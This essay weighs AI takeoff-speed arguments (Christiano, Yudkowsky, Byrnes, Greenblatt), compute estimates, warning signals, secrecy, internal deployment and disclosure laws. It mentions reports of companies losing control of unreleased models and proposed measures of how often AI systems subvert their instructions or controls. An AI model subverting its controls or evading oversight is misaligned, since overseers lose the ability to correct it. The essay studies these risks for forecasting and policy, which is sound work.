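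The word "slow" is a little misleading, because Christiano thinks AI will have large effects earlier than a believer in a sudden takeoff would expect. Superintelligence would therefore arrive in a world that AI had already transformed. Governments and companies would have had some practice dealing with AI, but perhaps only a few years.

His argument depends on competition. If AI is obviously valuable, many groups will spend heavily on it, and they will already have made the easy improvements. He accepts that a single project can leap ahead in a neglected field, but expects AI near the human level to be the least neglected field in the world.

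Christiano applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. At some point, AI will double the pace of the whole field of AI research. The next doubling might take six months, the one after that three months, and so on. The total is 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months, so even his version ends in an explosion. But the explosion begins when AI is contributing about as much to research as people are, which would be hard for researchers to miss. If a system could take off in a day, he argues, an earlier one could have taken off in a month, and would have done so first.

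Human evolution looks like a counterexample to gradual progress, because people and chimpanzees have very similar brains but only people have built spacecraft. Christiano's explanation is that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the ability to develop technology. A quality that is not being selected for can jump when something else changes. AI developers constantly select for usefulness, which makes a similar jump less likely.

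### Yudkowsky's replies

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a 2021 debate on this question. Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff, but he still gave a fast takeoff, as defined by his own economic test, about a one-in-three chance. He gave the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky has in mind a 10–20% chance.

Yudkowsky agreed that a slightly worse version would exist, but thought it might exist for only an hour. His example was the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, the reaction dies out, and after 10,000 generations the number of neutrons has fallen to about one part in 22,000. If each generation is 1.001 times as large, the number rises about 22,000-fold over the same 10,000 generations and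 keeps growing until something stops it. The two piles are almost identical, and an hour's work could turn the first into the second.

Yudkowsky also denied that a system with 95% of the necessary ideas would have close to 95% of the effect. No currency launched the year before Bitcoin used most of the same ideas and handled a tenth as many payments. Chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's machinery but have made no progress toward reaching the Moon. Evolution may not have been selecting for technology, but a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain still produced an animal that could learn almost anything. He concluded that such changes are possible and that AI researchers might come across one too.

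Another reply challenged the economic test. Scientists can design a vaccine in a day, but testing and approval take much longer. If most of the delay in an economy comes from rules and institutions, better AI may do little to speed up growth until it is powerful enough to bypass them. World output could then stay on its usual path until a takeoff. This is a good objection to using output as a warning sign, but AI researchers could still see gradual progress inside their laboratories.

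Yudkowsky also rejected the assumption about competition. Christiano's argument depends on people knowing roughly which path leads to powerful AI, so that nobody can spend $1 billion on it before others have spent $100 million. In Yudkowsky's view, breakthroughs often happen in parts of a large field where few people are working. In 1903, plenty of money went into transport, but very little into aircraft like the Wright brothers'. By the same reasoning, heavy spending on language models would not protect anyone against a leap in some other kind of AI.

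The two tried to find a bet that would separate their views and mostly failed, because Yudkowsky's scenario looks much like ordinary progress until shortly before it ends. Christiano did predict that weak coding assistants would give way to slightly better ones, which would speed up programming a great deal before any takeoff. Language models have followed that course, and METR's time horizons rose quickly but through many intermediate models. Yudkowsky had declined to predict anything so specific, and neither a stall nor a leap in coding tools would have surprised him. The record therefore favours Christiano's account of language models, but is much weaker evidence about a method that nobody has found yet.

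### Greenblatt's reply to Byrnes

In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that Christiano's reasoning would apply to a new method too. Researchers would have a weak version before the complete one, and they would probably combine it with language models, so at first it would just add to the existing trend. The new method would also start out inefficient. He expects somebody to use a huge cluster of chips to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

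He also disputes that the new method would have to work without imitation. The brain may make little use of it, but developers could change the algorithm and add, say, 10²⁶ FLOP of training on the best human text. They would want to because this would give them a useful product sooner. The method would then first succeed at a lower level of ability, and progress through the human range would be smoother.

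Byrnes replied that this would probably do more harm than good. If Alice had a module in her brain that made her repeat whatever Bob said, it would get in the way of her understanding. He also thinks that language models mainly lack whatever the cortex does. Researchers already know about the brain's other tricks, such as learning from rewards, and use them where they help.

Greenblatt answered that language models do more than reproduce their training data. For example, training on miscellaneous code makes them better at many other tasks. He thinks all that matters is whether developers can find some way to benefit from human data, even if the brain's algorithm couldn't use it directly.

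Greenblatt probably has the stronger argument here, because Byrnes would need every attempt to combine the two approaches to fail. But a combination that does no better than a language model wouldn't count against Byrnes, because his 30 person-years begin only when the new method does something impressive that language models can't. A weak version could exist for ten years without giving any warning, as long as language models were better at everything people wanted.

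This makes his claim easier to defend but also narrower. Greenblatt himself expects a takeoff of about six months to a few years, with some chance of around a decade. Their forecasts perhaps differ by only a year or two. They disagree far more about whether the new method would be running during that time in a few enormous data centres, doing work that people had heard of, or on a handful of chips in an obscure laboratory.

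### What could slow it down

Byrnes challenges anyone who expects a gradual takeoff to name a bottleneck that would let the new method do impressive things yet keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. If developers could easily improve the system by running it faster or running more copies, they would do so, and something else would become the limit. He can't think what that would be.

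Another commenter suggested that the first useful version could fall well short of superintelligence simply because many ideas are needed. If the brain's algorithm contains 20 innovations, each useful and hard to discover, researchers might build something impressive after finding a few and then need years to find the rest. The early system might be as capable as an unskilled person, or it might be brilliant but prohibitively expensive.

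Greenblatt's answer is that the first version would be inefficient. He imagines it needing 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime to match top experts, while doing better than them at some tasks. Bringing that factor down to one would then take a long time. The two answers are compatible. If each of 20 innovations halves the compute required, a system with only ten of them needs 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as much compute as the finished version.

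If the estimate of 3 × 10²³ FLOP for a lifetime is right, this first version would need 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest training runs of 2025 were already about that size, so the biggest companies could run it, but a basement project could not. The time needed to remove the thousandfold inefficiency depends on the pace of research, so the table gives results for three estimates of past progress in language models.

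| Fall in the compute needed | Source of the estimate | Time to close a thousandfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times a year | Byrnes, for core learning algorithms since 2018 | 26 years |
| Half every eight months | Epoch AI, for 2012 to 2023 | 6.6 years |
| 16 to 60 times a year | MIRI, for 2023 to 2025 | 1.7 to 2.5 years |

Byrnes doesn't think these rates would carry over to a brain-like system. In a note he added to his post in July 2026, he argued that language models' long series of improvements came from their heavy reliance on data and compute, which such a system would not share. He also expects that once people understand in outline how the brain works things out, they could search about 100,000 detailed neuroscience papers for any trick they were still missing.

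That is possible, but no one has yet worked out from those papers how the cortex works, and it is hard to know how many of them describe something a programmer could use. A new method usually has some easy early gains, so the 26-year figure is probably too high. The answer depends on whether a system with half the parts works badly or not at all, because extra compute can make up only for working badly.

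### What happened in Go

Go is the best-documented case of AI passing from below the best humans to far above them, and both sides of the debate cite it. Programs took many years to improve from beginner to strong amateur. Then, in about two years, Google's DeepMind raised their level of play from below professional to beyond any human.

The first AlphaGo began by imitating human games. It used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and combined them with a search through possible continuations. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, used a single network and learned only by playing against itself. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) stressed that it discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and still passed the best humans after three days of training. People had simplified the design and AI had not improved itself,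 but the result still looked to him like a sudden takeoff in one game.

Two months later, DeepMind used the same approach for chess. After about a day of training, its AlphaZero program beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs in the world. But AlphaZero also had far better hardware. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post estimated that it had about 5,000 times as much processing power during the games, and that Stockfish might have improved by about 240 rating points with the same advantage. A 240-point lead is worth about 80% of the points in a match, slightly more than the commenter thought AlphaZero had scored. The calculation was rough, but it shows that gains from extra compute can easily be mistaken for gains from a new method.

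Byrnes considers AlphaZero the closest analogy to a brain-like AI. It could not learn from human play, so it had to learn from scratch. Most of the work was in getting it to the level of a good player, and going from there to superhuman play took hardly any further research.

Christiano attributed the same events to money. Go had been a neglected problem, and a single programmer had written most of Zen, one of the better programs. When DeepMind, a large laboratory, took up the problem, it made several years' worth of progress at once. Christiano guessed that playing strength plotted against research spending would rise fairly smoothly, though he admitted he did not know the history in detail. If he is right, a similar jump is unlikely in AI in general, because rich laboratories are already working on it.

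Byrnes compared language models to older game-playing programs that relied on imitation and human rules of thumb, and compared the next paradigm to the AlphaGo family. Greenblatt thinks this comparison helps his own side, because the older programs were not very far behind human players before self-play overtook them. To him, this suggests that language models would first automate a large share of human work, and that a new method would then pass the best people over a year or two with vast amounts of compute.

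Later work on Go also supports his view that the first success takes a lot of compute. The roboticist Eric Jang said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that KataGo, an open-source program from 2020, cut the compute needed to train a very strong player from scratch by a factor of 40. If he was comparing it with DeepMind's programs of 2017, efficiency improved about 3.4 times a year, and a thousandfold improvement at that pace would take between five and six years. In Go, a large laboratory succeeded first and a program that needed much less compute followed, which is the opposite of the order in Byrnes's scenario.

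Go is also limited as evidence, because a program can play against itself as fast as its chips allow and the rules determine who won. AlphaGo Zero played about 5 million games, more than 100 times as many as a person would play at two a day for 60 years. An AI learning to run a company could not get that much practice in three days. Yudkowsky expected his opponents to fall back on this point, and proposed that everyone write it down as an assumption and watch for evidence against it. Byrnes answers that a brain-like system would need far less practice.

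### How much compute separates skilled from superhuman

Greenblatt tried to measure the distance in Go using standard deviations, which describe how widely players' abilities are spread. If ability follows a bell curve, a skilled player who is 2 standard deviations above the median is better than about 98% of players. The best of several hundred thousand human players is about 4.5 above the median. Greenblatt counts a program as strongly superhuman at 7.5, which is 3 above the best human. A program that starts at the skilled level has to gain 5.5 standard deviations to get there.

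If each tenfold increase in compute adds *r* standard deviations, the program needs

10^(5.5 / *r*)

times as much compute. At 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase, this is about 24 times. At 2 it is 560 times, and at 1.2 it is 38,000 times.

The highest of these rates comes from AlphaGo Zero's training. Between hour 15 and hour 40, the program went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat better than the best. It gained about 1.9 standard deviations from 2.7 times as much training, a rate of a little over 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase. Greenblatt warns that comparing two points within one run can make progress look too fast, since developers normally change the size of the network when they have more compute. He settles on a rate of 2 to 4 for Go, and concludes that going from skilled to strongly superhuman would take roughly 30 to 300 times as much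 compute.

For AI in general, he uses a rate of about 1.2, based mostly on exams that both people and language models have taken. GPT-4 had the equivalent of 10 to 30 times as much compute as GPT-3.5, and beat it by 0.5 to 1.9 standard deviations, depending on the exam. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved by about 1 standard deviation on programming and mathematics contests, and each probably used about ten times as much reinforcement learning as the one before. Redwood Research stresses that the margins of error are huge.

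A brain-like method might improve more with each tenfold increase in compute. People with larger brains tend to score slightly higher on intelligence tests. An increase of one standard deviation in brain size is about 12% more volume, and is associated with an IQ about 0.3 standard deviations higher. A tenfold increase in brain size equals about 20 successive increases of 12%, which would raise IQ by about 6 standard deviations. At that rate, going from skilled to superhuman would take only about eight times as much compute. Greenblatt gives this calculation little weight, partly because ageing and harmful mutations can reduce both brain size and intelligence. He also notes that larger AI models need more training data, which might lower the gain to 3 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. But this is the only one of these estimates based on the kind of system Byrnes has in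 mind.

### What existing data centres would add

Unlike most technologies, a new AI method might not need new factories before people can use it on a large scale. It could probably run on the chips in the enormous data centres that companies have already built for language models. OpenAI, for example, was reportedly training GPT-6 Astra on about 100,000 advanced chips.

If Byrnes is right, training a system at the skilled human level takes 2 × 10²² FLOP. The third column of the table shows how long 100,000 chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take to supply the larger amounts. The last column covers the case where the first skilled version already needs the largest existing data centre. Further progress then has to wait for new chips and better algorithms, which together are equivalent to about a 15-fold increase in compute each year, according to Redwood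 Research.

| Standard deviations per tenfold increase | Extra compute needed | Time if the first version is cheap | Time if it needs the largest data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 times | 1.3 hours | 1.2 years |
| 2 | 560 times | 31 hours | 2.3 years |
| 1.2 | 38,000 times | 3 months | 3.9 years |

The times for a cheap first version are underestimates, because chips rarely run at full speed, some training steps have to happen one after another, and the team would have to adapt its software to a much larger system. Even so, going from a skilled system to a strongly superhuman one might take only weeks or months. At the 2025 price of $200,000 for 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the three amounts of compute would cost about $320,000, $7.5 million and $510 million, and an ordinary start-up could afford the first two.

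If the first version already needs the largest data centre, the same rates of improvement produce a takeoff of one to four years, which is close to Greenblatt's own forecast. AI systems that could do research would shorten it. The outcome therefore depends less on how steeply ability rises with compute than on how much compute the first skilled version needs. If that version needs little compute, the data centres that now make AI projects visible would provide spare compute to anyone who had the new method and could rent or buy access.

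A project with a long lead could choose to go slowly and test each version. Byrnes thinks this would require excellent secrecy and would realistically stretch the takeoff by months rather than years.

### The assumptions that matter most

Byrnes's conclusion depends most on the new method having no valuable partial version. If a version with half the parts could do something that language models can't, even at 1,000 times the final cost, large companies would have a reason to build it, and its first successes would come well before a superintelligence that runs on a gaming graphics card. The evidence from past AI methods is mostly against this assumption. AlexNet could only label photographs and made plenty of mistakes, but it was good enough to start a race to develop the method. The early GPT models also attracted attention despite being weak.

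Christiano and Greenblatt's argument works only if a useful half-finished version is possible and somebody builds it. If that version does well only with a data centre's worth of compute, someone who controls a data centre has to be willing to spend that compute on an unproven idea, even though language models offer a safer return. Neural networks were in a similar position for a long time before 2012 because they needed more data and computing power than anyone was giving them. A new method could also spend years like this while its inventors, who lacked the compute to run it at full scale, worked on reducing the amount it needed.

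## What outsiders could see before a new method worked

Even if a system went from weak to superhuman in one training run, somebody would first have had the idea for it, probably after reading other people's papers, and then found money, colleagues and chips to try it. How much warning outsiders got would depend on which of these steps left evidence they could see, and on whether anyone understood that evidence in time.

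### How much time past shifts gave

| Shift | First public precursor | First striking result | Wide recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical methods for language | 1988: IBM's proposal for translation | No single result | About 2000 |
| Deep learning | 1986: backpropagation | 2012: AlexNet | 2013–2014 |
| Transformers | September 2014: attention | June 2017: translation records | 2019–2020: GPT-2 and GPT-3 |
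| Reasoning models | January 2022: chain-of-thought prompting | September 2024: o1-preview | January 2025: DeepSeek's R1 |

Some of these dates are judgement calls. Deep learning's first striking result could equally be the traffic-sign contest of 2011.

The gap between the precursor and the striking result was 26 years for deep learning, but less than three years for transformers and reasoning models. Recognition took another four months to three years. It was fastest for reasoning models, probably because many more people were following AI by 2024.

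The table makes precursors look more useful than they were, because it includes only the ones that led to working methods. Anyone reading the literature in 1986 or 2014 also came across many ideas that failed. Striking results were a more reliable warning. AlexNet and o1-preview were both far below superintelligence, so people who had overlooked the earlier papers got a second chance to notice the new method. Under Byrnes's assumptions, there might be no second chance, because the first striking result and superintelligence could arrive in the same week.

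### Papers and code

A paper can show how a method works years before the method matters, and published code lets anyone test it. No other signal is as early or as detailed. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects the decisive work to appear publicly, with papers on arXiv and code on GitHub. If he is right, outsiders will have the information but fail to recognise its importance.

Byrnes also says that almost everyone he can think of who is trying to replace language models with something more powerful describes the work in words that sound like safety research, such as "controllability", "robustness" and "interpretability". He thinks these people are generally sincere, but campaigners and officials who worry about language models could easily mistake them for allies. This is one person's impression of a small field, and nobody has checked it with a survey.

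More careful reading might not help much, since small experiments can hide how much a method gains from compute. Repeating the experiments at a larger scale would reveal more, and the computing is affordable. A chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second takes less than 12 days to supply 10²¹ FLOP, so 100 chips could test 1,000 published ideas at that scale in about four months. It would be harder to find enough skilled people to adapt each idea and choose good settings for it. The tests would also miss any idea that still lacked an essential part.

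Papers reveal much less about the methods of the leading companies, which had stopped publishing most details by 2024.

### Money, people and machines

Funding and hiring show who believes in an idea, often long before there is a product, but seldom what the idea is. Sutskever's company has raised $7 billion, and outsiders still know very little about its methods. A project like the one Byrnes describes might not even attract as much attention. If each researcher cost $500,000 a year, his upper limit of 30 person-years would cost $15 million, an ordinary sum for a start-up to raise.

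*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that outside groups could use public sources to estimate how many researchers a company has and how it divides its compute between uses. If a company's research compute grew quickly while its research staff shrank, AI would probably be doing more of the work. These estimates could give early warning of a takeoff driven by automated AI research, but would reveal little about a new idea that 15 people were working on.

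Chips and power are the hardest signals to hide when a project is large, because construction and grid connections start long before training. At about one kilowatt per chip, 100,000 chips use 100 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 80,000 American homes. The ten chips in Byrnes's estimate would use 10 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car. He thinks knowing where all the giant data centres are and what code they run would help governments only marginally, because tens of thousands of groups could afford to train a system with the new method.

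Cloud companies might notice a small team once its method worked and it tried to rent a great many chips, but perhaps only weeks before the end of the takeoff. A team inside a large AI company would not need to rent chips.

### The missing papers on nuclear fission

Secrecy can itself be a signal to outsiders. After German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, physicists in several countries rushed to publish on it. In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in the United States, asked colleagues to hold back results that might help someone build a bomb, but a French group published anyway. In 1940 American physicists set up a committee to review fission papers before publication, and journals began to withhold the sensitive ones.

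In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov and a colleague reported that uranium atoms sometimes split without a neutron hitting them. Flyorov expected physicists abroad to respond. In early 1942, while serving in the Soviet air force, he looked through foreign journals in a university library in Voronezh and found no response and no other new work on fission. The best-known American nuclear physicists seemed to have stopped publishing. He concluded that the United States was working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet project. This was more than three years before the first nuclear test.

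Soviet spies had also been reporting on British bomb research since the autumn of 1941, so it is unclear how much Flyorov's letter added. Wartime censorship hid the Manhattan Project from the general public until August 1945, though not from Soviet intelligence, even though the project employed more than 100,000 people.

Withholding papers also kept useful facts from rivals. Enrico Fermi's group in the United States found that very pure graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to be suitable for a reactor, but did not publish the result. German physicists tested less pure graphite, got discouraging results and relied on heavy water, which was much harder to obtain.

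Someone could try Flyorov's method on AI by looking for researchers who suddenly stop publishing. Software could check every author and topic at once, and it might find a group of colleagues who stopped at the same time. But Flyorov knew to check fission, because it was famous and physicists already suspected that it could produce a bomb. Nobody knows which topic researchers would stop publishing on before the next AI paradigm.

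It is also much more common now for AI researchers to stop publishing, because many join companies that keep their methods secret. Suppose that ten people stop publishing in a given year to work on a secret breakthrough. If ten others stop for ordinary reasons, half of those who stopped are working on the breakthrough, but if 990 others stop, only 1% are. And if the crucial work appears openly, as Byrnes expects, the people doing it won't have stopped publishing.

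### Released products and unreleased systems

A product is the easiest signal to understand because anyone can try it, but the developer decides when to release it. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) point out that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all spent months inside their companies before release. When they wrote in August 2025, OpenAI had a model that had reached gold-medal level at the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, and it did not plan to release that model for months. Outsiders knew about the result but could not test the model.

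Internal deployment means using an AI system only inside the organisation that developed it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced systems this way first, because AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers. A company whose system doubled the pace of research would make a year's progress in six months. If it sold the system, its rivals would speed up too. Stix and colleagues therefore expect companies to release less over time, and think some systems may never be released.

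They acknowledge that outsiders know little about how companies use AI internally, so their argument relied mainly on incentives. Competition for customers has also pushed companies to release models quickly, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. But outsiders can't tell what a company is holding back, even when it releases models often.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why AI systems used only inside a company are hard to oversee. Once a company releases a system, users report problems, researchers test it, journalists write about it and rivals examine it. Internal use produces none of this evidence. No customers depend on a stable version of an internal system, so it can also change continuously, and a description of it may soon be out of date. Regulators then need information to decide where to look, but can get it only by looking.

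Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures that could fill part of the gap. They include how researchers divide their time, how much a company spends on compute rather than staff, how often it uses AI for high-stakes decisions, and how often AI systems subvert their instructions or controls. Companies could give governments the more sensitive figures in confidence, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide from governments a sharp speedup at one company. If one of five equally productive companies tripled its pace of research and the others stayed the same, the industry total would rise by only 40%.

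If Byrnes is right that nobody would use the early versions of a new paradigm for real work, records of how a company used AI would look normal until the new paradigm worked.

### The cryptographic findings of 2026

In 2026 Anthropic published some of its models' discoveries in cryptography and withheld others. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks in detail. One greatly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other is a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing them posed little danger.

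Later findings did affect systems in use, and the public learned about them in stages. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged government agencies that handle sensitive systems to upgrade their encryption. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA called new discoveries by leading AI companies, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". The next day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that there was a new, valid discovery. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) adds that the agency had heard about it from the United States through classified channels.

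Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, and said they had tightened security around their most capable models.

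The companies had good reasons to withhold the methods, which could help attackers. But without the dates, outsiders cannot work out how much earlier the government knew than the public. They also cannot tell whether the discoveries came from a new way of training AI or from more training of the existing kind.

Anthropic and OpenAI needed to say something about the weaknesses they found because other organisations have to replace the vulnerable cryptography. A company with a better learning algorithm would have no such need. Governments may also sometimes prefer less research or less openness. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research.

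However, two competitors made these discoveries separately, which counts against the idea that one company could keep a long lead. Companies using similar methods seem likely to reach similar results around the same time. The evidence is less reassuring about a method that only one group is pursuing.

### Whether a secret would keep

Leaks have given different amounts of warning. The first report on Q* came nearly ten months before o1, while the report on Astra's design came about two days before the release. Delaney and Acharya also list security failures. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and learned how its researchers designed models, and in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Such failures show that these companies struggle to keep secrets, but someone who steals a secret has little reason to warn the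 public.

Whistleblowers can provide better evidence, because they know what a system does and may have documents. In a September 2026 letter to the US Senate, ARI (2026) and other campaign groups cited several whistleblower accounts and complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. But a whistleblower has to recognise the danger first, and staff working on a method that still looks unimpressive may see nothing to report.

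Staff also carry secrets when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Sutskever left OpenAI to start his own company. These moves spread ideas to rivals more than to the public. A small team would be less likely to leak. If each person had a 2% chance of leaking in any year, a project with 30 person-years of work would have about a 45% chance of at least one leak. With a thousand people working for two years, at least one leak would be almost certain.

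Investors and customers also press companies to disclose. Leading companies have to pay for enormous data centres, and Anthropic has had to answer to public shareholders since it sold shares to the public in November 2026. But shareholders do not usually learn trade secrets, and a project that needed only ten chips would hardly need investors.

A company might also decide that secrecy is not worthwhile because rivals will catch up anyway. DeepSeek matched o1-preview within 130 days. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. That estimate compares models that outsiders can use, and rivals would find it harder to copy a system they had never seen. Four months might also be longer than the whole takeoff.

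### What the law requires now

Several governments now require AI companies to disclose information whether or not they want to. The table covers the three main laws.

| Law | Which developers it covers | What they must report | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Those training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties apply only if yearly revenue also exceeds $500 million | A public safety framework, a public report with each new model, a summary of risks from internal use every three months, and serious incidents, usually within 15 days | From January 2026 |
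| New York's RAISE Act | The same as California | Much the same, but incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Usually those training a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | A safety framework, a detailed report on each model before it reaches the market, and serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | From August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

Illinois has passed a similar law that also requires yearly independent audits from 2028. The auditors will check whether companies followed the required procedures, not whether their models are safe.

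California's quarterly summary requirement is the most useful of these duties for early warning because it covers systems that a company uses but has not released. The company sends the summary to the state's emergency services office in confidence, so officials could receive a warning that the public never sees. Kwon and Casper note that officials do not get the underlying test results and cannot independently check what a company tells them. The law also leaves important terms vague. For example, its coverage of internal use depends partly on the word "extensively", which it does not define.

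The European code requires a detailed report when a model goes on the market, but officials must rely mainly on the company's general safety framework for internal systems. The company also decides which changes to a model are important enough to require a new assessment.

California protects employees who work on risk if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. Kwon and Casper found no such protection in New York's law as of January 2026.

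American companies have also made voluntary promises. In September 2026, six of them signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has since given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

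### What the bills would add

Hashim and colleagues compare three bills before Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. According to *Reining in AI is a world-wide effort* (Kyler, 2026), its original version would have required public transparency reports, whistleblower protections and the reporting of serious incidents to the Commerce Department.

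The SAFE AI Act would do the most about hidden systems. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use as well as before release. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improved. But most of these measures would not come into force for 18 months, almost as long as Byrnes's upper limit for the entire takeoff.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a similar set of proposals on 30 November 2026. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. They might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. This wait would guarantee some warning time if the company disclosed when it began.

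### Whether these rules would catch a cheap method

The three laws in force or about to take effect all use training compute as the main test for which developers they cover. The table compares their thresholds with estimates from the debate between Byrnes and his critics.

| Training run | Compute | EU limit of 10²⁵ FLOP | California and New York limit of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess for a brain-like system | 2 × 10²² FLOP | 500 times too small | 5,000 times too small |
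| The estimate for a human lifetime | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 33 times too small | 330 times too small |
| An inefficient first version, as Greenblatt expects | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 30 times over | 3 times over |

The laws would therefore cover the kind of takeoff Greenblatt expects, if the developer also had enough revenue, but would miss the kind Byrnes expects. The revenue rules could also exclude a small research group, which might have no income.

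Lawmakers could lower the limits, but the cut would have to be large. At 2025 prices, a run of 10²² FLOP cost about $7,000, and ten chips could finish it in under two weeks. A limit that low would cover a huge number of start-ups and university groups. Even 10²⁵ FLOP is controversial. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks objected to that limit in a bill drafted by Anthropic because he thought it would eventually affect much smaller companies. Byrnes thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate people who play with toy models and publish the results that the idea is not worth discussing.

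The European AI Office has more flexibility, because it can apply the rules to a model below the limit. But it would have to know about the model first, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before they reach the market.

Evaluators inside the largest companies could detect a method that needs little compute if one of those companies invented it and the rules covered small training runs too. Even then, they might underestimate the danger. Byrnes expects a brain-like system to keep learning, so it could fail a test and work out the answer within days. Testing it before internal use would then tell evaluators little about what it could do a month later.

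Disclosing a cheap method also carries a risk. Byrnes warns that if people learned how such a system worked, many more groups could build one and the takeoff would become even faster. But if the developers kept the method secret, the public could not assess the danger. Officials could avoid part of this problem by asking for a confidential report on what a system could do, without asking how it worked.

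Such a duty could apply to anyone whose system passed a certain test, however little compute it used. It would depend on small groups knowing about the rule, running the test and reporting the result honestly. It would also give very little warning in Byrnes's fastest case, where a system might pass the test only days before it became superintelligent.

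## Whether forecasters have recognised coming advances

A paper, a leak or a test score gives useful warning only if somebody understands what it means. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that hardly anyone would understand such signs in time. Since 2021, contests and expert panels have measured how well people predict AI progress.

### The fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky begins *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke slowly filled the room. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it responded only 10% of the time. Five out of eight groups of three ordinary students did nothing, even when they started coughing. The students were each trying to look calm while checking how the others reacted,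 so they all appeared calm to one another.

Yudkowsky argued that AGI will have no equivalent of a fire alarm. An alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but it gets people out of the building because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. In his view, there may be many signs that AGI is approaching, but experts will always be able to dispute what they mean.

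His case is partly historical. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he produced one. If the inventors could not foresee their own advances, people who knew less had little chance of doing so.

Yudkowsky also thought that researchers judge how far away AGI is by how hard their own work feels. That feeling can't show that AGI is far off, because work at the frontier is always difficult, even as the tools improve. He estimated that one graduate student could do in a week almost anything that the whole field had been able to do with neural networks five years earlier.

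Achievements are also hard to interpret, because the first impressive task a computer masters is likely to be one whose difficulty people had overestimated. When the chess program Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people learned something about AI, but also that chess was easier than it looked.

At one conference, a panel of well-known researchers had just agreed that AGI was very far off when Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. Only two answered, both hesitantly. One said that AI would not reach 80% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then scoring 50% to 60%, and within a few months one reached about 70%.

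Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Yudkowsky picked cases in which the advance came soon, and he acknowledged that people had also said "fifty years" when the advance really was fifty years away. He cited a survey in which one group of AI researchers expected that in 44 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, while another group expected the automation of every occupation to take 121 years. A commenter pointed out that the second group had first given dates for a series of increasingly difficult occupations, which probably pushed their last answer later.

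Another commenter compared the problem to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. Similarly, if a breakthrough has a 5% chance of happening each year, a rational forecaster will keep estimating "about twenty years" until it happens. Forecasters can therefore be surprised without having made a mistake, but they would be wrong to conclude from an average wait of twenty years that nothing will happen in the next two.

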